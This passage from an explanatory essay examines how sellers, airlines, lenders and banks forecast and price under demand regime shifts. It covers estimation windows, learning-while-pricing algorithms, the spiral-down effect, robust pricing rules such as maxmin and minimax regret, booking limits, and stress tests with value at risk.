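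where $\delta$ is the size of the shift, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ the numbers of observations from before and after the break. The best share of old data in the window is $\sigma^2/(2v_2\delta^2)$, or all of the available history if that comes to 1 or more. Two weeks after the shop's fall of 8, this is 6%, which rounds to no old weeks at all. If sales had fallen by only 3, the best window would include two old weeks, and the error would be 6.25 instead of 8. If they had fallen by 2 or less, the shop should keep everything.

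Pesaran and Timmermann also find that old data are more useful if the noise increased at the break. *Finite Sample Forecast Properties and Window Length Under Breaks in Cointegrated Systems* (2022) finds that old data can also help in systems of several series that drift together.

In practice, the firm knows neither the date nor the size of the break. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest two ways to deal with this. The firm can test several windows on its most recent forecasts and use the one that did best, which may work well after a large, clear break. Or it can average the forecasts from several windows, which is likely to work better when breaks are small. The midpoint in the table shows why averaging is appealing. In calm times its error is less than half the short window's, and it still reacts to a lasting fall faster than the long window does.

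For an ordinary shop, the choice of window may matter less than these errors suggest. Suppose demand was $100 - 2p$ before the fall, and the shop knows that each increase of 1 in the price loses two sales. If its estimate of the level is off by $e$, its price is off by $e/4$ and it loses $e^2/8$ in revenue. Two weeks into the lasting fall, it loses about 2.5 a week with the short window and 6.9 with the long one, out of a possible 1,058. These losses are small because revenue barely changes near the best price. A company that buys houses loses in proportion to its error, so overpaying by 5% costs it 5% of the price.

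### Learning while pricing

The shop in that example already knew how sales respond to price. A seller who doesn't know has to try different prices, and must keep trying them if demand can change. Keskin and Zeevi, in *Chasing Demand* (2017), work out how much revenue this costs. In their model, demand in period $t$ is

$$D_t = \alpha_t + \beta_t p_t + \epsilon_t$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is noise, and both $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ can change over $T$ periods as long as the total squared change stays below a limit $B$. They measure regret as the share of the best possible revenue that the seller loses in each period, added up over all periods.

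If demand may change gradually, every pricing method has a worst-case regret of at least

$$c\,B^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

for some constant $c$. The reason is that demand can move by an amount so small that finding the change costs about as much as ignoring it. A moving window achieves this growth rate. The seller charges each of two test prices at regular intervals, fits a line to the tests inside the window, and otherwise charges the best price according to that line. With the smallest setting their proof covers, a seller with a horizon of 1,000 days would test on two days in every 20 and use tests from the last 400 days. In their own simulation, Keskin and Zeevi used a setting that makes the window a sixteenth as long. The theory determines how the window should grow with the horizon, but gives little guidance on its actual length.

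If changes are abrupt and always exceed some minimum size, regret can grow as slowly as $\sqrt{T}\log T$. The seller keeps all its data until sales at a test price differ clearly from earlier sales at that price, then discards everything and starts again. Sudden changes are easier to handle than slow drift, even though any of them can make all the seller's data worthless at once, because the seller can detect them, while a slow drift may never be detected.

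These results apply to the very long run. When the number of periods rises from 10,000 to a million, $T^{2/3}$ grows about 22-fold and $\sqrt{T}\log T$ about 15-fold. But if both had a constant of 1 in front, $\sqrt{T}\log T$ would be smaller only after about 24 million periods. The constant for abrupt changes also grows as the minimum change shrinks, and can quadruple when the minimum is halved. So a seller with a few thousand customers can't conclude much from the ranking.

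Keskin and Zeevi use different methods for the two kinds of change, so the seller has to know which kind to expect. Jiang and Zhao remove this requirement. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret of their algorithm is at most of the order of the smaller of

$$\sqrt{s\,d\,T} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{dT} + d^{1/3}V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$$

where $s$ is the number of stable periods, $d$ the number of customer and product features, and $V$ the amount of change, which counts less if it affects features that rarely occur. They also prove that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

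The software usually charges the best price under its current model. During randomly scheduled test periods, it adds or subtracts a fixed amount at random. It then fits a new model to the test data alone and starts again from scratch if that model explains the data much better than the current one. Frequent short tests catch large, sudden changes, while less frequent, longer tests catch small or gradual ones.

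In simulations with ten features, the algorithm never restarted when demand was stable, and restarted three times when demand changed abruptly three times. When demand rose and fell smoothly, it restarted about ten times across 10,000 customers and 31 times across 400,000. A moving window did much worse than the algorithm when demand was stable, because it kept discarding data that were still good.

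The random schedule of price tests also matters, because tests at regular times can miss changes in demand. Jiang and Zhao built an artificial market in which demand was low whenever an earlier method ran its regular price tests and high the rest of the time, so the method never detected a change. A shop that tests prices only on Monday mornings could have the same problem.

### Restarts and refusals

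*Nonparametric Learning and Earning with One-Point Feedback under Nonstationarity* doesn't assume that demand follows any particular formula. The software moves its price slightly in a random direction and uses the resulting revenue to estimate whether to raise or lower the price. Suppose demand is $60 - 2p$ and the current price is 25. A price of 26 brings in 208, and a price of 24 brings in 288. In its simplest form, the method gives revenue a plus sign after an increase and a minus sign after a decrease, so these count as +208 and −288. Their average is −40, which is the rate at which revenue changes with price at 25, so the software should lower its price. But the software sees only one of the two numbers in each period, and each is far from −40, so it needs many periods to find the direction reliably.

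The method also restarts at regular intervals to discard old information. If the seller doesn't know how fast the market changes, another layer of software runs several restart schedules and gives more weight to those that earn more. In Keskin and Zeevi's simulation, an older method that also combined revenue-based price steps with regular restarts did worse than a moving window, because each restart discarded information that the method then had to relearn. But true demand in that simulation was linear, which gave the moving window an advantage.

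*Optimal Contextual Pricing in Non-Stationary Environments* studies a seller who sees only whether buyers accept or refuse a price. Such a seller should react faster to falls in demand than to rises. Suppose buyers value a product at 50 and the seller charges 49. If the value falls to 48, the seller loses the whole sale. If it rises to 52, the seller still makes the sale but misses out on 3. The seller can detect the fall immediately because buyers refuse, but can't detect the rise because they keep accepting. The paper's algorithm sets a safe price slightly below its estimate of the value, so that a tiny fall doesn't trigger a restart. It restarts as soon as a buyer refuses a safe price, and also at regular intervals in case values have risen.

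Its regret grows roughly like $\sqrt{TV}$, but this rate isn't comparable with the others because $V$ measures change differently here and the benchmark is a seller who knows every buyer's exact value. The immediate restart depends on the assumption that a buyer's features determine the value exactly, whereas in a real shop one refusal is very weak evidence of a change.

| | What the seller observes | What it assumes about demand | What it must know about the changes |
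|---|---|---|---|
| Keskin and Zeevi | Units sold | A straight line | Whether they are abrupt or gradual, and the minimum size if abrupt |
| Jiang and Zhao | Units sold or purchases, and features | A known type of formula | Nothing |
| *Nonparametric Learning and Earning* | Revenue | Revenue has a single smooth peak or plateau | Nothing, if it uses the extra layer |
| *Optimal Contextual Pricing* | Purchase or refusal, and features | Features determine each buyer's value exactly | A limit on the total change |

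### What the guarantees take for granted

All four methods assume that the seller learns the result of each price before setting the next one. This is reasonable for an online shop but not for a mortgage lender, which may wait years to see how its loans perform, however often it refits its model.

The methods also assume that price tests do no harm beyond the revenue they lose. In Jiang and Zhao's simulations, the best price was 1 in the low season and 2.67 in the high season, and the test prices were 1 above or below the software's estimate. A low-season test could therefore roughly double the price, which few real shops would do. After each restart, the published algorithm also charges random prices across the whole allowed range, which was 0.1 to 10. With ten features and 400,000 customers, about 300 customers get random prices after each restart under the recommended settings.

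Using the wrong demand formula may be less of a problem. In *On the (surprising) sufficiency of linear models for dynamic pricing*, Besbes and Zeevi (2012) study how much revenue a seller loses by using a simple model that differs significantly from true demand. As Keskin and Zeevi summarise the argument, a smooth demand curve is nearly straight over a short stretch, so a linear model works well if the seller tests prices near the best one. But just after a regime shift, the seller may be testing prices far from the new best one.

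Jiang and Zhao also assume that the mix of customers stays the same while their response to prices changes. Both changed for airlines in 2020. *Nonparametric Learning and Earning* explicitly assumes that today's price doesn't affect future demand. It lists several situations where this fails, such as when customers judge a price against earlier ones or wait for a better offer, or when competitors respond.

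### Too little price variation

A seller who always charges the price that looks best may never find out that it's wrong. Suppose weekly demand is $60 - 2p$, so the best price is 15 and earns 450. If the software estimates demand as $40 - p$, it will calculate a best price of 20. At that price the seller sells 20 units, exactly as the model predicted. Each week's sales therefore seem to confirm the model, and the seller keeps earning 400 a week instead of 450. Economists call this incomplete learning. Refitting the model every day wouldn't help, because all the new data are for the same price.

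A short window makes the problem worse unless the seller runs larger price tests, which reduce revenue. Suppose the price alternates between 19.5 and 20.5, and weekly sales have the same noise as before, with a standard deviation of 4. After four weeks, the standard error of the estimated slope is 4, twice the size of the true slope, so the estimate can't reliably show that higher prices reduce sales. After 26 weeks, the standard error is about 1.6. Alternating between 17 and 23 instead reduces it to 0.7 in four weeks, but charging 3 above or below the best price costs 18 a week, or 4% of revenue.

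Keskin and Zeevi conclude that a seller in a changing market should collect more information in total than one in a stable market, but keep less of it. Experimenting more isn't always worth the money, though. *Optimal Experimentation in a Changing Environment* (Keller and Rady, 1999) studies a monopolist whose demand curve changes at random. They find that the best policy is either to experiment heavily and track demand well or to experiment moderately and track it poorly, depending on how much the seller discounts future profits and how often demand changes. The best policy can switch abruptly between the two. A seller may therefore be right to accept a slightly outdated model.

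### The spiral-down effect

Updating can also make a correct forecast worse, through the spiral-down effect that Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt analysed in 2006. It occurs when customers who would pay the full fare buy a cheap ticket if one is available, and the forecasting software counts them as demand for cheap tickets.

Suppose a plane has 100 seats and fares of $400 and $150. Sixty customers would pay $400 if they had to, and another sixty would pay only $150. They arrive in mixed order, and everyone buys a $150 ticket while any remain. For simplicity, the airline reserves as many seats as it expects to sell at $400, and it forecasts that each flight will sell as many $400 tickets as the previous one did. Its first forecast is 60, which is correct.

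| Flight | Forecast and seats held back | Cheap tickets sold | Full-fare tickets sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 40 | $22,000 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 30 | $21,000 |
| 3 | 30 | 70 | 25 | $20,500 |
| Eventually | 20 | 80 | 20 | $20,000 |

On the first flight, the airline sells 40 cheap tickets, 20 of them to customers who would have paid $400. Another 40 customers pay $400, and the airline concludes that it held back too many seats for full-fare customers. It offers more cheap tickets on the next flight, and more customers who would have paid $400 buy them. The usual correction for customers the airline turned away doesn't help, because full-fare tickets never run out while its forecast of full-fare demand is falling.

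The airline's other figures look better, with the plane going from 80% to 100% full and the forecast error shrinking from 20 tickets to zero. An analyst who judged the software by its accuracy would think it had improved, even though revenue has fallen by $2,000 a flight. The airline would have earned $24,000 by selling no cheap tickets.

Faster updating speeds up this spiral. If the airline gave only 10% of the weight to the latest flight, the forecast for the fourth flight would be about 54 instead of 25. It would still end up at 20, so slow updating only gives staff more time to notice. To fix the problem, the airline has to learn how many cheap-ticket buyers would have paid more, for example by closing the cheap fare early on a few randomly chosen flights. A regime shift can also start a spiral in a system that used to work. For instance, if the airline drops the rules that kept business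 travellers away from cheap tickets, its old forecasts stop separating the two groups.

### Prices that follow demand

Good adaptation can make sales records misleading even when every sale is recorded correctly. Suppose demand is $60 - 2p$ in weak weeks and $100 - 2p$ in strong ones, and the software always finds the best price. It sells 30 units at a price of 15 in weak weeks and 50 units at a price of 25 in strong weeks. A line through these two points slopes upwards, as if raising the price by 1 brought in two more sales. A model fitted to these data would lead the software to raise prices without limit.

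The more closely the software follows demand, the harder it is to separate the effect of the price from the effect of the demand that led the software to choose it. For the same reason, the results on estimation windows don't carry over directly to pricing. Pesaran and Timmermann's formulas assume inputs that are independent of all past and future errors, which they acknowledge is often unrealistic. A price that depends on last week's sales violates that assumption.

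Random price tests solve this particular problem. If the seller tosses a coin each weak week to choose between a price of 14 and 16, it sells 32 units at 14 and 28 at 16. The demand curve is the same in both cases, so comparing them gives the true slope of −2. Jiang and Zhao's random price increases and decreases work the same way.

Sometimes the firm's own decisions prevent it from collecting the data. If a lender stops lending to a group of borrowers after a bad quarter, it gets no new repayment records for them, so it can't use its model to tell when they have become safe again. The faster the lender reacts to losses, the more often it will cut off a group because of bad luck. It could keep collecting repayment data by continuing to make a few small loans to the group, at the risk of losing money on them.

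Adaptation can also change the behaviour the model is meant to measure. If a shop cuts its prices after every slow week, customers who wait for the cut make the next week slow too, and the software cuts prices again. The same kind of loop can occur in financial markets when risk limits tighten in a crisis and force banks to sell. In the shop's case, a random price test lasting a few days might overstate the effect of a permanent cut, because customers respond more strongly to a brief discount.

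### Updating different parts at different speeds

The airline and house-buying cases from 2020 to 2022 provide little evidence on whether faster updating raises profits. A proper test would run the same software at two update speeds in similar markets and compare profits. The closest result is Amadeus's own figure of a 30% improvement in accuracy at SAS, but its method changed several things at once. Zillow's forecasts lagged behind rising prices in early 2021, and a faster model would probably have raised its offers sooner. Whether it would also have lowered them in time that summer depends on how far ahead it projected recent growth.

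A shop could update some parts of its forecast faster than others, as the Amadeus method did. It would estimate the level of demand from recent weeks and the effect of price from a much longer period. This works very well if demand falls from $100 - 2p$ to $60 - 2p$, because the old slope is still correct and, apart from noise, one week's sales are enough to find the new best price.

If the slope changes instead, so that demand becomes $100 - 4p$, the shop sells nothing at its old price of 25. Still assuming a slope of −2, it concludes that demand is now $50 - 2p$ and charges 12.5, which happens to be the best price. It then sells 50 units, far more than it expected, and raises the price to 18.75. The price swings up and down and settles near 16.7, where the shop earns 556 a week instead of the possible 625. That is much better than selling nothing, but the shop will stay there as long as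 old data dominate its estimate of the slope. It could calculate the new slope from its sales during the swings, because a line through 50 units at 12.5 and 25 units at 18.75 has a slope of −4.

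## Can prices be set without trusting the demand forecast?

Detecting a regime shift and adapting to it both require data from the new regime, but a seller can set a robust price before the shift happens. The seller lists the demand conditions that might hold and picks a price that does tolerably well in all of them. This usually means giving up some revenue in the conditions the seller expects.

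### Risk, ambiguity and three decision rules

Suppose demand next month will be either $100 - 2p$ or $60 - 2p$. If the seller knows that the first is 90% likely, it faces only risk. Average demand is $96 - 2p$, and the best price is 24. If the seller has no basis for choosing 90% or any other number, it faces ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about which probability distribution is right.

In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the standard account of one response, the maxmin rule. The seller considers a set of possible distributions and chooses the price with the highest expected revenue under the worst of them. Here the worst case is always demand of $60 - 2p$, so the seller sets a price of 15.

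The minimax-regret rule minimises the largest possible regret. *Intertemporal Pricing Under Minimax Regret* (Caldentey, Liu and Lobel, 2016) traces the rule to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951. In the example, the rule gives a price of 20, which has a regret of 50 under either demand curve.

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, also economists, developed a third rule for a decision-maker who has a reference model but doesn't fully trust it. The seller chooses its price by solving

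$$\max_p \min_Q \left\{ E_Q[R(p)] + \theta\, D(Q\,\|\,P) \right\}$$

where $R(p)$ is revenue, $P$ is the reference model, $Q$ is an alternative and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The last term is a penalty that makes distant alternatives count for less. A large $\theta$ means the seller trusts its reference model. A small $D$ also means a long detection delay, so this rule gives most weight to the alternatives that a detector would be slow to find.

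A simpler version with a fixed penalty works for the two demand curves. Suppose the reference model is $100 - 2p$, and the seller adds 880 to the revenue it calculates from the alternative, $60 - 2p$. The reference model gives the lower total below a price of 22, and the alternative does above 22. The seller charges 22, where the two totals are equal.

| Rule | Price | Revenue if demand is $100-2p$ | Revenue if demand is $60-2p$ |
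|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the reference model | 25 | 1,250 | 250 |
| Penalty of 880 | 22 | 1,232 | 352 |
| Minimax regret | 20 | 1,200 | 400 |
| Maxmin | 15 | 1,050 | 450 |

### One buyer whose value could be anything

*Pricing without Priors* (Bergemann and Schlag, 2008) studies a seller who knows only the range in which a buyer's value lies. If that range is 0 to 1, the maxmin rule is useless, because the worst possible buyer values the product at 0 and no price earns anything from that buyer.

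Minimizing the worst-case regret gives a sensible price. If the seller charges a fixed price $p$ and the buyer's value is just below it, the seller loses a sale worth almost $p$. If the value is 1, the seller makes the sale but misses out on $1-p$. The larger of these two losses is smallest at a price of 1/2, where the worst-case regret is 1/2.

A random price can do better. Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, gives the solution, which is to draw the price from the range between $1/e$ (about 0.37) and 1 with density $1/p$. A buyer with a value $v$ in this range buys whenever the price is at or below $v$, so expected revenue is

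$$\int_{1/e}^{v} p \cdot \frac{1}{p}\, dp = v - \frac{1}{e}$$

and the regret is $1/e$ whatever $v$ is. A buyer with a value below $1/e$ never buys, but the seller then loses less than $1/e$.

| Buyer's value | Regret at a fixed price of 0.5 | Expected regret with the random price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

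No pricing rule has a worst-case average regret below $1/e$. Suppose that for every $p$ between $1/e$ and 1, a share $1/(ep)$ of buyers would pay at least $p$. Every price in that range then earns $1/e$ per buyer on average, and lower prices earn less. Buyers value the product at $2/e$ on average, so the seller's average regret is at least $1/e$.

The guarantee applies to the average over many draws. If the seller draws a price of 0.90 and the buyer's value is 0.89, there is no sale and the seller loses the 0.89. Random prices may also annoy customers. Van Eck, Kleer and van Leeuwaarden (2025), in *Robust Competitive Ratio for Deterministic Monopoly Pricing*, study only fixed prices because these are simple, transparent and better for trust.

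Caldentey and colleagues instead vary the price over time, usually starting high and marking it down. They show that a seller who doesn't know how many customers are willing to wait for the markdown should price as if all of them were. Unlike software that recalculates its prices every week, their seller has to commit to the whole price schedule in advance, because minimising regret again halfway through could lead to different prices.

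A contract that lets the seller inspect later can reduce regret further. In *Distributionally Robust Contract Design with Deferred Inspection*, a 2025 paper, such a contract lowers the worst-case regret to $3 - 2\sqrt{2}$, about 0.17, for values between 0 and 1.

### Why the choice of rule matters in a slump

Computer scientists often use a fourth criterion, the competitive ratio, which is the seller's revenue as a share of the best possible revenue. The seller maximises the lowest value this share can take. Hartline compares it with maxmin and minimax regret for a buyer whose value lies between 1 and some upper limit. With an upper limit of 10, his formulas give:

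| Rule | Lowest expected revenue | Lowest share of best revenue | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin (always charge 1) | 1 | 10% | 9 |
| Competitive ratio | 0.30 | 30% | 7.0 |
| Minimax regret | 0 | 0% | 3.7 |

The minimax-regret rule never sets a price below 3.7. It prices out poorer buyers because the seller can't lose much on any one of them. If a slump pushes everyone's value below 3.7, the seller makes no sales. A firm that mainly fears a collapse in demand would therefore do better with one of the other two rules, or with a lower upper limit.

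The competitive ratio also has a weakness, because it depends on what counts as zero. Hartline acknowledges this but replies that zero has a natural meaning in his applications, such as no revenue. That is reasonable for an airline once it has decided to operate a flight. But if the flight costs $20,000 and the best possible revenue is $24,000, a guarantee of two-thirds of that revenue, or $16,000, allows a loss of $4,000.

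### Demand close to a reference model

Most sellers know more than a range. *Robust monopoly pricing* (Bergemann and Schlag, 2011) assumes that true demand lies near a reference distribution, and finds that the seller should charge less than the price that would be optimal under that distribution, whether the criterion is maxmin or minimax regret.

Suppose buyers' values in the reference model are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a share $1-p$ of buyers accept a price $p$. The best price is 0.50, which earns 0.25 per buyer. If the true share could be lower by up to 0.1 at every price, a maxmin seller maximises $p(0.9-p)$ and charges 0.45. The lower price raises worst-case revenue per buyer from 0.2000 to 0.2025 and reduces revenue from 0.2500 to 0.2475 if the reference model is right, so both the gain and the loss are only about 1%.

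Minimising regret can lead to a lower price for a different reason. A small change in the distribution could leave many buyers with values just below the price. The seller would lose all those sales, whereas setting the price slightly too low would lose only the difference on each sale.

With the penalty rule, the price depends on $\theta$. For the same reference model and a single buyer, the best price is about 0.44 if $\theta$ is 1 and 0.30 if $\theta$ is 0.2. If the reference model is right, these prices lose about 1% and 16% of revenue, respectively. Andrew Lim and George Shanthikumar applied this approach to revenue management in 2007 and showed that a seller who uses the penalty to guard against a wrong model prices like one who trusts the model but dislikes risk.

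A robust price can be high, however. Suppose the seller knows only that buyers value the product at 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. At a price of 33, at least 74% of buyers must accept, which guarantees revenue of 24.5 per buyer, and no other fixed price guarantees more. The best robust price falls to 27 with a standard deviation of 20, and to about 20 with a standard deviation of 50. But if the seller also knows that nobody values the product above 100, a standard deviation of 50 is possible only if half the buyers value it at 0 and half at 100, so the best price is 100.

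*Distributionally robust monopoly pricing* (2024) finds this switch from low to high prices when the seller maximises worst-case revenue. Van Eck and colleagues find that prices also rise with large variances when the seller maximises the competitive ratio. The seller's assumption about the highest value can therefore reverse its response to greater uncertainty. That assumption is hard to check, because a shop that has never charged more than 30 has no data on sales at 100.

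### Seat limits without a forecast

Airlines can limit cheap seats without estimating demand. *Toward Robust Revenue Management* (Ball and Queyranne, 2009) sets these limits using the competitive ratio, which is the share of the best possible revenue that an airline earns in the worst case. Suppose a plane has 90 seats and fares of $400 and $200, and the airline sells at most 60 seats at the low fare. Ninety holidaymakers ask for seats first, and the airline doesn't know whether any business travellers will follow. If none do, it earns $12,000, when it could have earned $18,000 by selling every seat at the low fare. If 90 do, it earns $24,000, when it could have earned $36,000 by saving every seat for them. In both cases it earns two-thirds of the best possible revenue.

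| Who comes after the holidaymakers | Airline's revenue | Best possible revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $12,000 | $18,000 | 2/3 |
| 90 business travellers | $24,000 | $36,000 | 2/3 |

The airline has to decide how many cheap tickets to sell before it knows which case it is in. Selling more than 60 lowers its share of the best possible revenue in the second case, and selling fewer lowers it in the first. Sixty is therefore the best limit, and it guarantees at least two-thirds of the best possible revenue under any demand. In general, if the low fare is a fraction $r$ of the high one, both the limit (as a share of seats) and the guarantee are $1/(2-r)$. The guarantee weakens with more fares, falling to one-half with three fares that are each double the one below.

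The next table applies this rule to the airline from the pandemic example, which has 100 seats, fares of $400 and $150, and plenty of holidaymakers. The airline sells at most 61 seats at $150 and holds back the other 39, which guarantees it 61% of the best possible revenue.

| Average high-fare demand | Limit from pre-pandemic data (43 held) | Limit from pandemic data (8 held) | No forecast (39 held) | Best limit |
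|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $23,200 | $17,000 | $23,050 | $23,200 |
| 20 | $16,550 | $17,000 | $17,150 | $19,100 |
| 8 | $11,750 | $16,500 | $12,350 | $16,500 |

The limit that uses no forecast loses almost no revenue in normal times and narrowly beats both forecasts when half the business travellers return. But it earns only 75% of the best revenue when none return. Its good result in the first row is partly luck, because normal demand on this route suits a limit of 39. On a route where high-fare demand averages 80, with a standard deviation of 12, it would earn $24,750 a flight instead of about $33,200.

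These booking limits assume that nobody who would pay the high fare buys a cheap ticket instead. Such purchases caused the spiral-down effect. In *On Policies for Single-leg Revenue Management with Limited Demand Information*, Ma, Simchi-Levi and Teo remove this assumption and keep the same guarantee. Their method draws prices at random, as in Bergemann and Schlag's problem, and tends to charge more as seats run out.

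### Using bounds on demand

An airline that knows something about demand can get a stronger guarantee. *Revenue Management with Limited Demand Information* needs only a lower and an upper bound on demand for each fare. Suppose between 10 and 40 people will want the high fare on the 90-seat plane, and holidaymakers will always fill the rest. If the airline holds back 23 seats for high-fare passengers, it is sure of earning at least about 87% of the best possible revenue. Lan (2023) also uses such bounds, but lets the airline adjust how cautious it is.

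Airlines also sell connecting flights, so a single booking can use seats on several planes. *Robust Controls for Network Revenue Management* (Perakis and Roels, 2010) extends maxmin and minimax regret to networks of flights, with new and changing markets in mind. Its methods produce the same kinds of booking limits and bid prices that airlines already use, which should make them easier to adopt.

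### Vinod's proposal for airlines in 2020

Vinod, then chief scientist at Sabre, wanted airlines to minimise their maximum regret instead of maximising profit, even if this meant forgoing some revenue. He proposed that an airline adjust prices or capacity when key measures fall short of its plan, but this doesn't involve calculating a minimax-regret price or booking limit. Price changes and promotions usually work immediately, while changes to flights take a few weeks.

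One key measure is the displacement rate, the share of customers asking for a fare class whom the airline turns away because that class is closed. The rate should rise steadily as fares fall. An airline that rejects 30% of the people asking for a $400 ticket but only 10% of those asking for a $150 ticket has probably set its booking limits badly, and it can find this out before the flight leaves.

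This advice is useful, but it relies on more forecasting than it appears to. The displacement rate requires an estimate of how many people the airline turned away, and the revenue plan depends on a view of future demand. If the plan is based on 2019, every measure will trigger an alarm in April 2020 without showing what the airline can realistically earn. Vinod offers no trial or simulation of the approach, so it is hard to say how much it would have helped.

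### The cost in normal times

Airlines have rarely treated robust methods as a priority. Vinod explains that simulations built on assumed inputs will always show ordinary revenue management earning more. This is partly due to their design. If a researcher draws demand from a known distribution and gives the ordinary model that same distribution, no robust method can beat it on average. The simulation measures the revenue a robust method gives up when the forecast is right, but never includes the wrong forecasts that the method is meant to protect against.

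The cost varies widely. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Bergemann and Schlag's random price earns 0.20 per buyer, 20% less than the best fixed price. If values are normally distributed with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the robust price of 33 earns about 6% less than the best price, 39. For the seat limits above, the cost ranged from under 1% to about 25%, depending on the route.

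Methods with the same worst-case guarantee can also have very different average results. Ma and colleagues tested several on 10,000 random sequences of customers for each combination of prices and starting stock. A method that ignored how many units were left performed poorly, although its guarantee matched that of their own method, which performed best. They compared only methods that don't forecast demand, so their experiments don't show how much a good forecast would have added.

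A company that buys houses loses sales as well as revenue when it prices cautiously. The high spreads that Opendoor adopted after 2022 were an informal kind of robust pricing, and they probably contributed to the fall in its purchases. A company can limit these losses by using robust prices only after a detector raises an alarm, while it has too little data to fit a new model. But it then loses the main advantage of robust pricing for decisions made before the alarm, including its purchases of the houses it already owns.

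### When the uncertainty comes from the same history

A robust method protects against the conditions in the seller's uncertainty set. *Decision-Dependent Distributionally Robust Optimization with Application to Dynamic Pricing* (2025) describes the usual way to build this set of plausible distributions, from historical data and a chosen level of robustness. A set built this way is a good defence against overfitting. Software that picks the price with the highest estimated revenue tends to pick one whose revenue it has overestimated, and preparing for somewhat worse demand corrects for that.

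Robust pricing offers much less protection against a regime shift. *A Certifying MCKP Framework for Γ-Robust Discrete Pricing* (2026) gives each product a range of possible demand around its forecast, and suggests that the standard error of the estimate could set the width. Suppose a shop has sold an average of 50 units a week for 100 weeks, with a standard deviation of 4. The standard error is 0.4, so a range of two standard errors either side runs from 49.2 to 50.8. If average sales then drop to 42, the drop of 8 units is ten times what the range allows for. Another 300 weeks of stable sales before the drop would have halved the range and made the shop look safer.

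The same framework limits how many products can reach their worst case together. With a limit of 5 out of 100, the prices are safe if demand for a few products falls short of the forecast, but in a recession demand for most of them will fall short at once. The mortgage models were wrong about defaults in a similar way. A larger limit would help, but the seller would have to choose it by judgement, because data from calm years would support a small one.

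Some recent work relies instead on assumptions about the shape of demand. *Pricing with an Informed Buyer* (2026) guarantees a share of the best revenue for any distribution that meets a regularity condition, and *Monopoly Pricing with Unknown Demand* (Weber, 2025) develops a similar guarantee for new products. These assumptions may hold up better than an estimated average when the level of demand changes, but a regime shift can break them too.

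### Outside the uncertainty set

If demand falls outside the assumed range, the guarantee no longer holds, and the seller can earn less than it would have with a more cautious rule. The airline that expected 10 to 40 high-fare customers held back 23 seats, which guaranteed it 87% of the best possible revenue within that range. If 90 high-fare customers turn up, it earns only 63%, less than the two-thirds it could have guaranteed without assuming any bounds. If none turn up, it earns 74%.

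The robust price of 33 fails in the same way. If the average value drops from 50 to 25 and the standard deviation stays at 10, there may be no buyers willing to pay 33, so the guaranteed revenue falls from 24.5 to zero. Bergemann and Schlag's random price depends on the assumed upper limit on buyers' values. If that limit is 1 and a buyer's value is actually 2, the seller earns 0.63 on average and its regret is 1.37, nearly four times the guaranteed maximum.

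Ball and Queyranne's limit holds up best because it uses only the fares and the number of seats, which the airline knows. But the airline has to choose the fares. If a slump leaves holidaymakers willing to pay only $120, an airline that offers fares of $150 and $400 will sell them nothing, whatever its booking limit. The guarantee still holds, because it compares the airline only with others that charge the same fares.

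## What do stress tests add to models fitted to history?

Robust pricing protects a seller only against the conditions it allows for, and firms usually draw those conditions from the same history as their forecasts. In a stress test, a firm instead assumes an event, such as a 20% fall in house prices, and works out how much it would lose. It doesn't have to estimate how likely the event is, so it can test events that look almost impossible based on its data.

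In 2005, some mortgage analysts accurately estimated the losses that a house-price "meltdown" would cause, but they thought a meltdown so unlikely that it hardly affected their forecast. A stress test would have left out the probability, so investors would have had to ask whether they could afford the loss.

A stress test still needs a model to estimate the loss the event would cause. The test can therefore fail because the event is too mild or because the model underestimates the damage, as in Standard & Poor's test of mortgage securities the same year.

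### Replays, designed scenarios and reverse tests

In a historical replay, a firm applies the changes from a past crisis to its current holdings. A lender could test its current loans against the fall of more than 20% in Massachusetts house prices between 1988 and 1992. Nobody can dismiss such an event as impossible, because it has already happened. But a replay can't include anything new. No replay using American crude oil prices from before 2020 would have included a negative price.

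A stress test can use a scenario that does not appear in the historical data. The Federal Reserve Board (2026) tested 32 large banks this year against a recession in which unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices fall by about 30%, and commercial property prices fall by 39%. The Board states that its scenarios are not forecasts. The designer of a scenario has to decide how far each variable moves and which ones move together, with little data to check either choice.

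A reverse stress test starts by assuming that the firm has failed and works back to the smallest event that would cause the failure. In September 2021, Zillow had $5.8 billion in shareholders' equity and unsold homes that had cost it about $4.1 billion, so even a total loss on those homes would not have wiped out its equity. With ten times as many homes and the same equity, a loss of about 14% on the homes would have done so.

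### Bank capital and the stress period

Banks measure much of their trading risk with value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. If daily returns are normal with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the 99% one-day VaR is

$$\text{VaR}_{99\%} = 2.33\,\sigma$$

The VaR is about 2.3% of the portfolio if daily volatility is 1%, and about 7% if it is 3%. The VaR therefore depends on which period the bank used to estimate $\sigma$.

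Before 2008, international rules let large banks base their capital for trading losses on VaR from recent data. The years before the crisis were calm, so the requirement was low when the crisis began. In 2009 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, added a second capital requirement called stressed VaR. Each bank recalculates VaR for its current portfolio using data from a year of severe stress, such as 2008, and holds capital against both figures.

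The committee later decided to replace both with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, fitted to a stress period. Several large jurisdictions have postponed this change. If returns are normal, expected shortfall is $2.34\,\sigma$, almost the same as the 99% VaR. The two measures differ more when large losses are rare. Suppose a position loses 50% of its value on one day in 200 and nothing on the others. Its 99% VaR is zero, because losses occur on fewer than 1% of days, but its expected shortfall is 10%.

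The next table compares the three approaches, assuming daily volatility is 1% in calm markets and 3% in both the stress period and a new crisis. It leaves out the multipliers and longer holding periods in the actual rules.

| Basis for capital | Calm market | New crisis |
|---|---|---|
| VaR on recent data | 2.3% | 7.0% |
| VaR on recent data plus stressed VaR | 9.3% | 14.0% |
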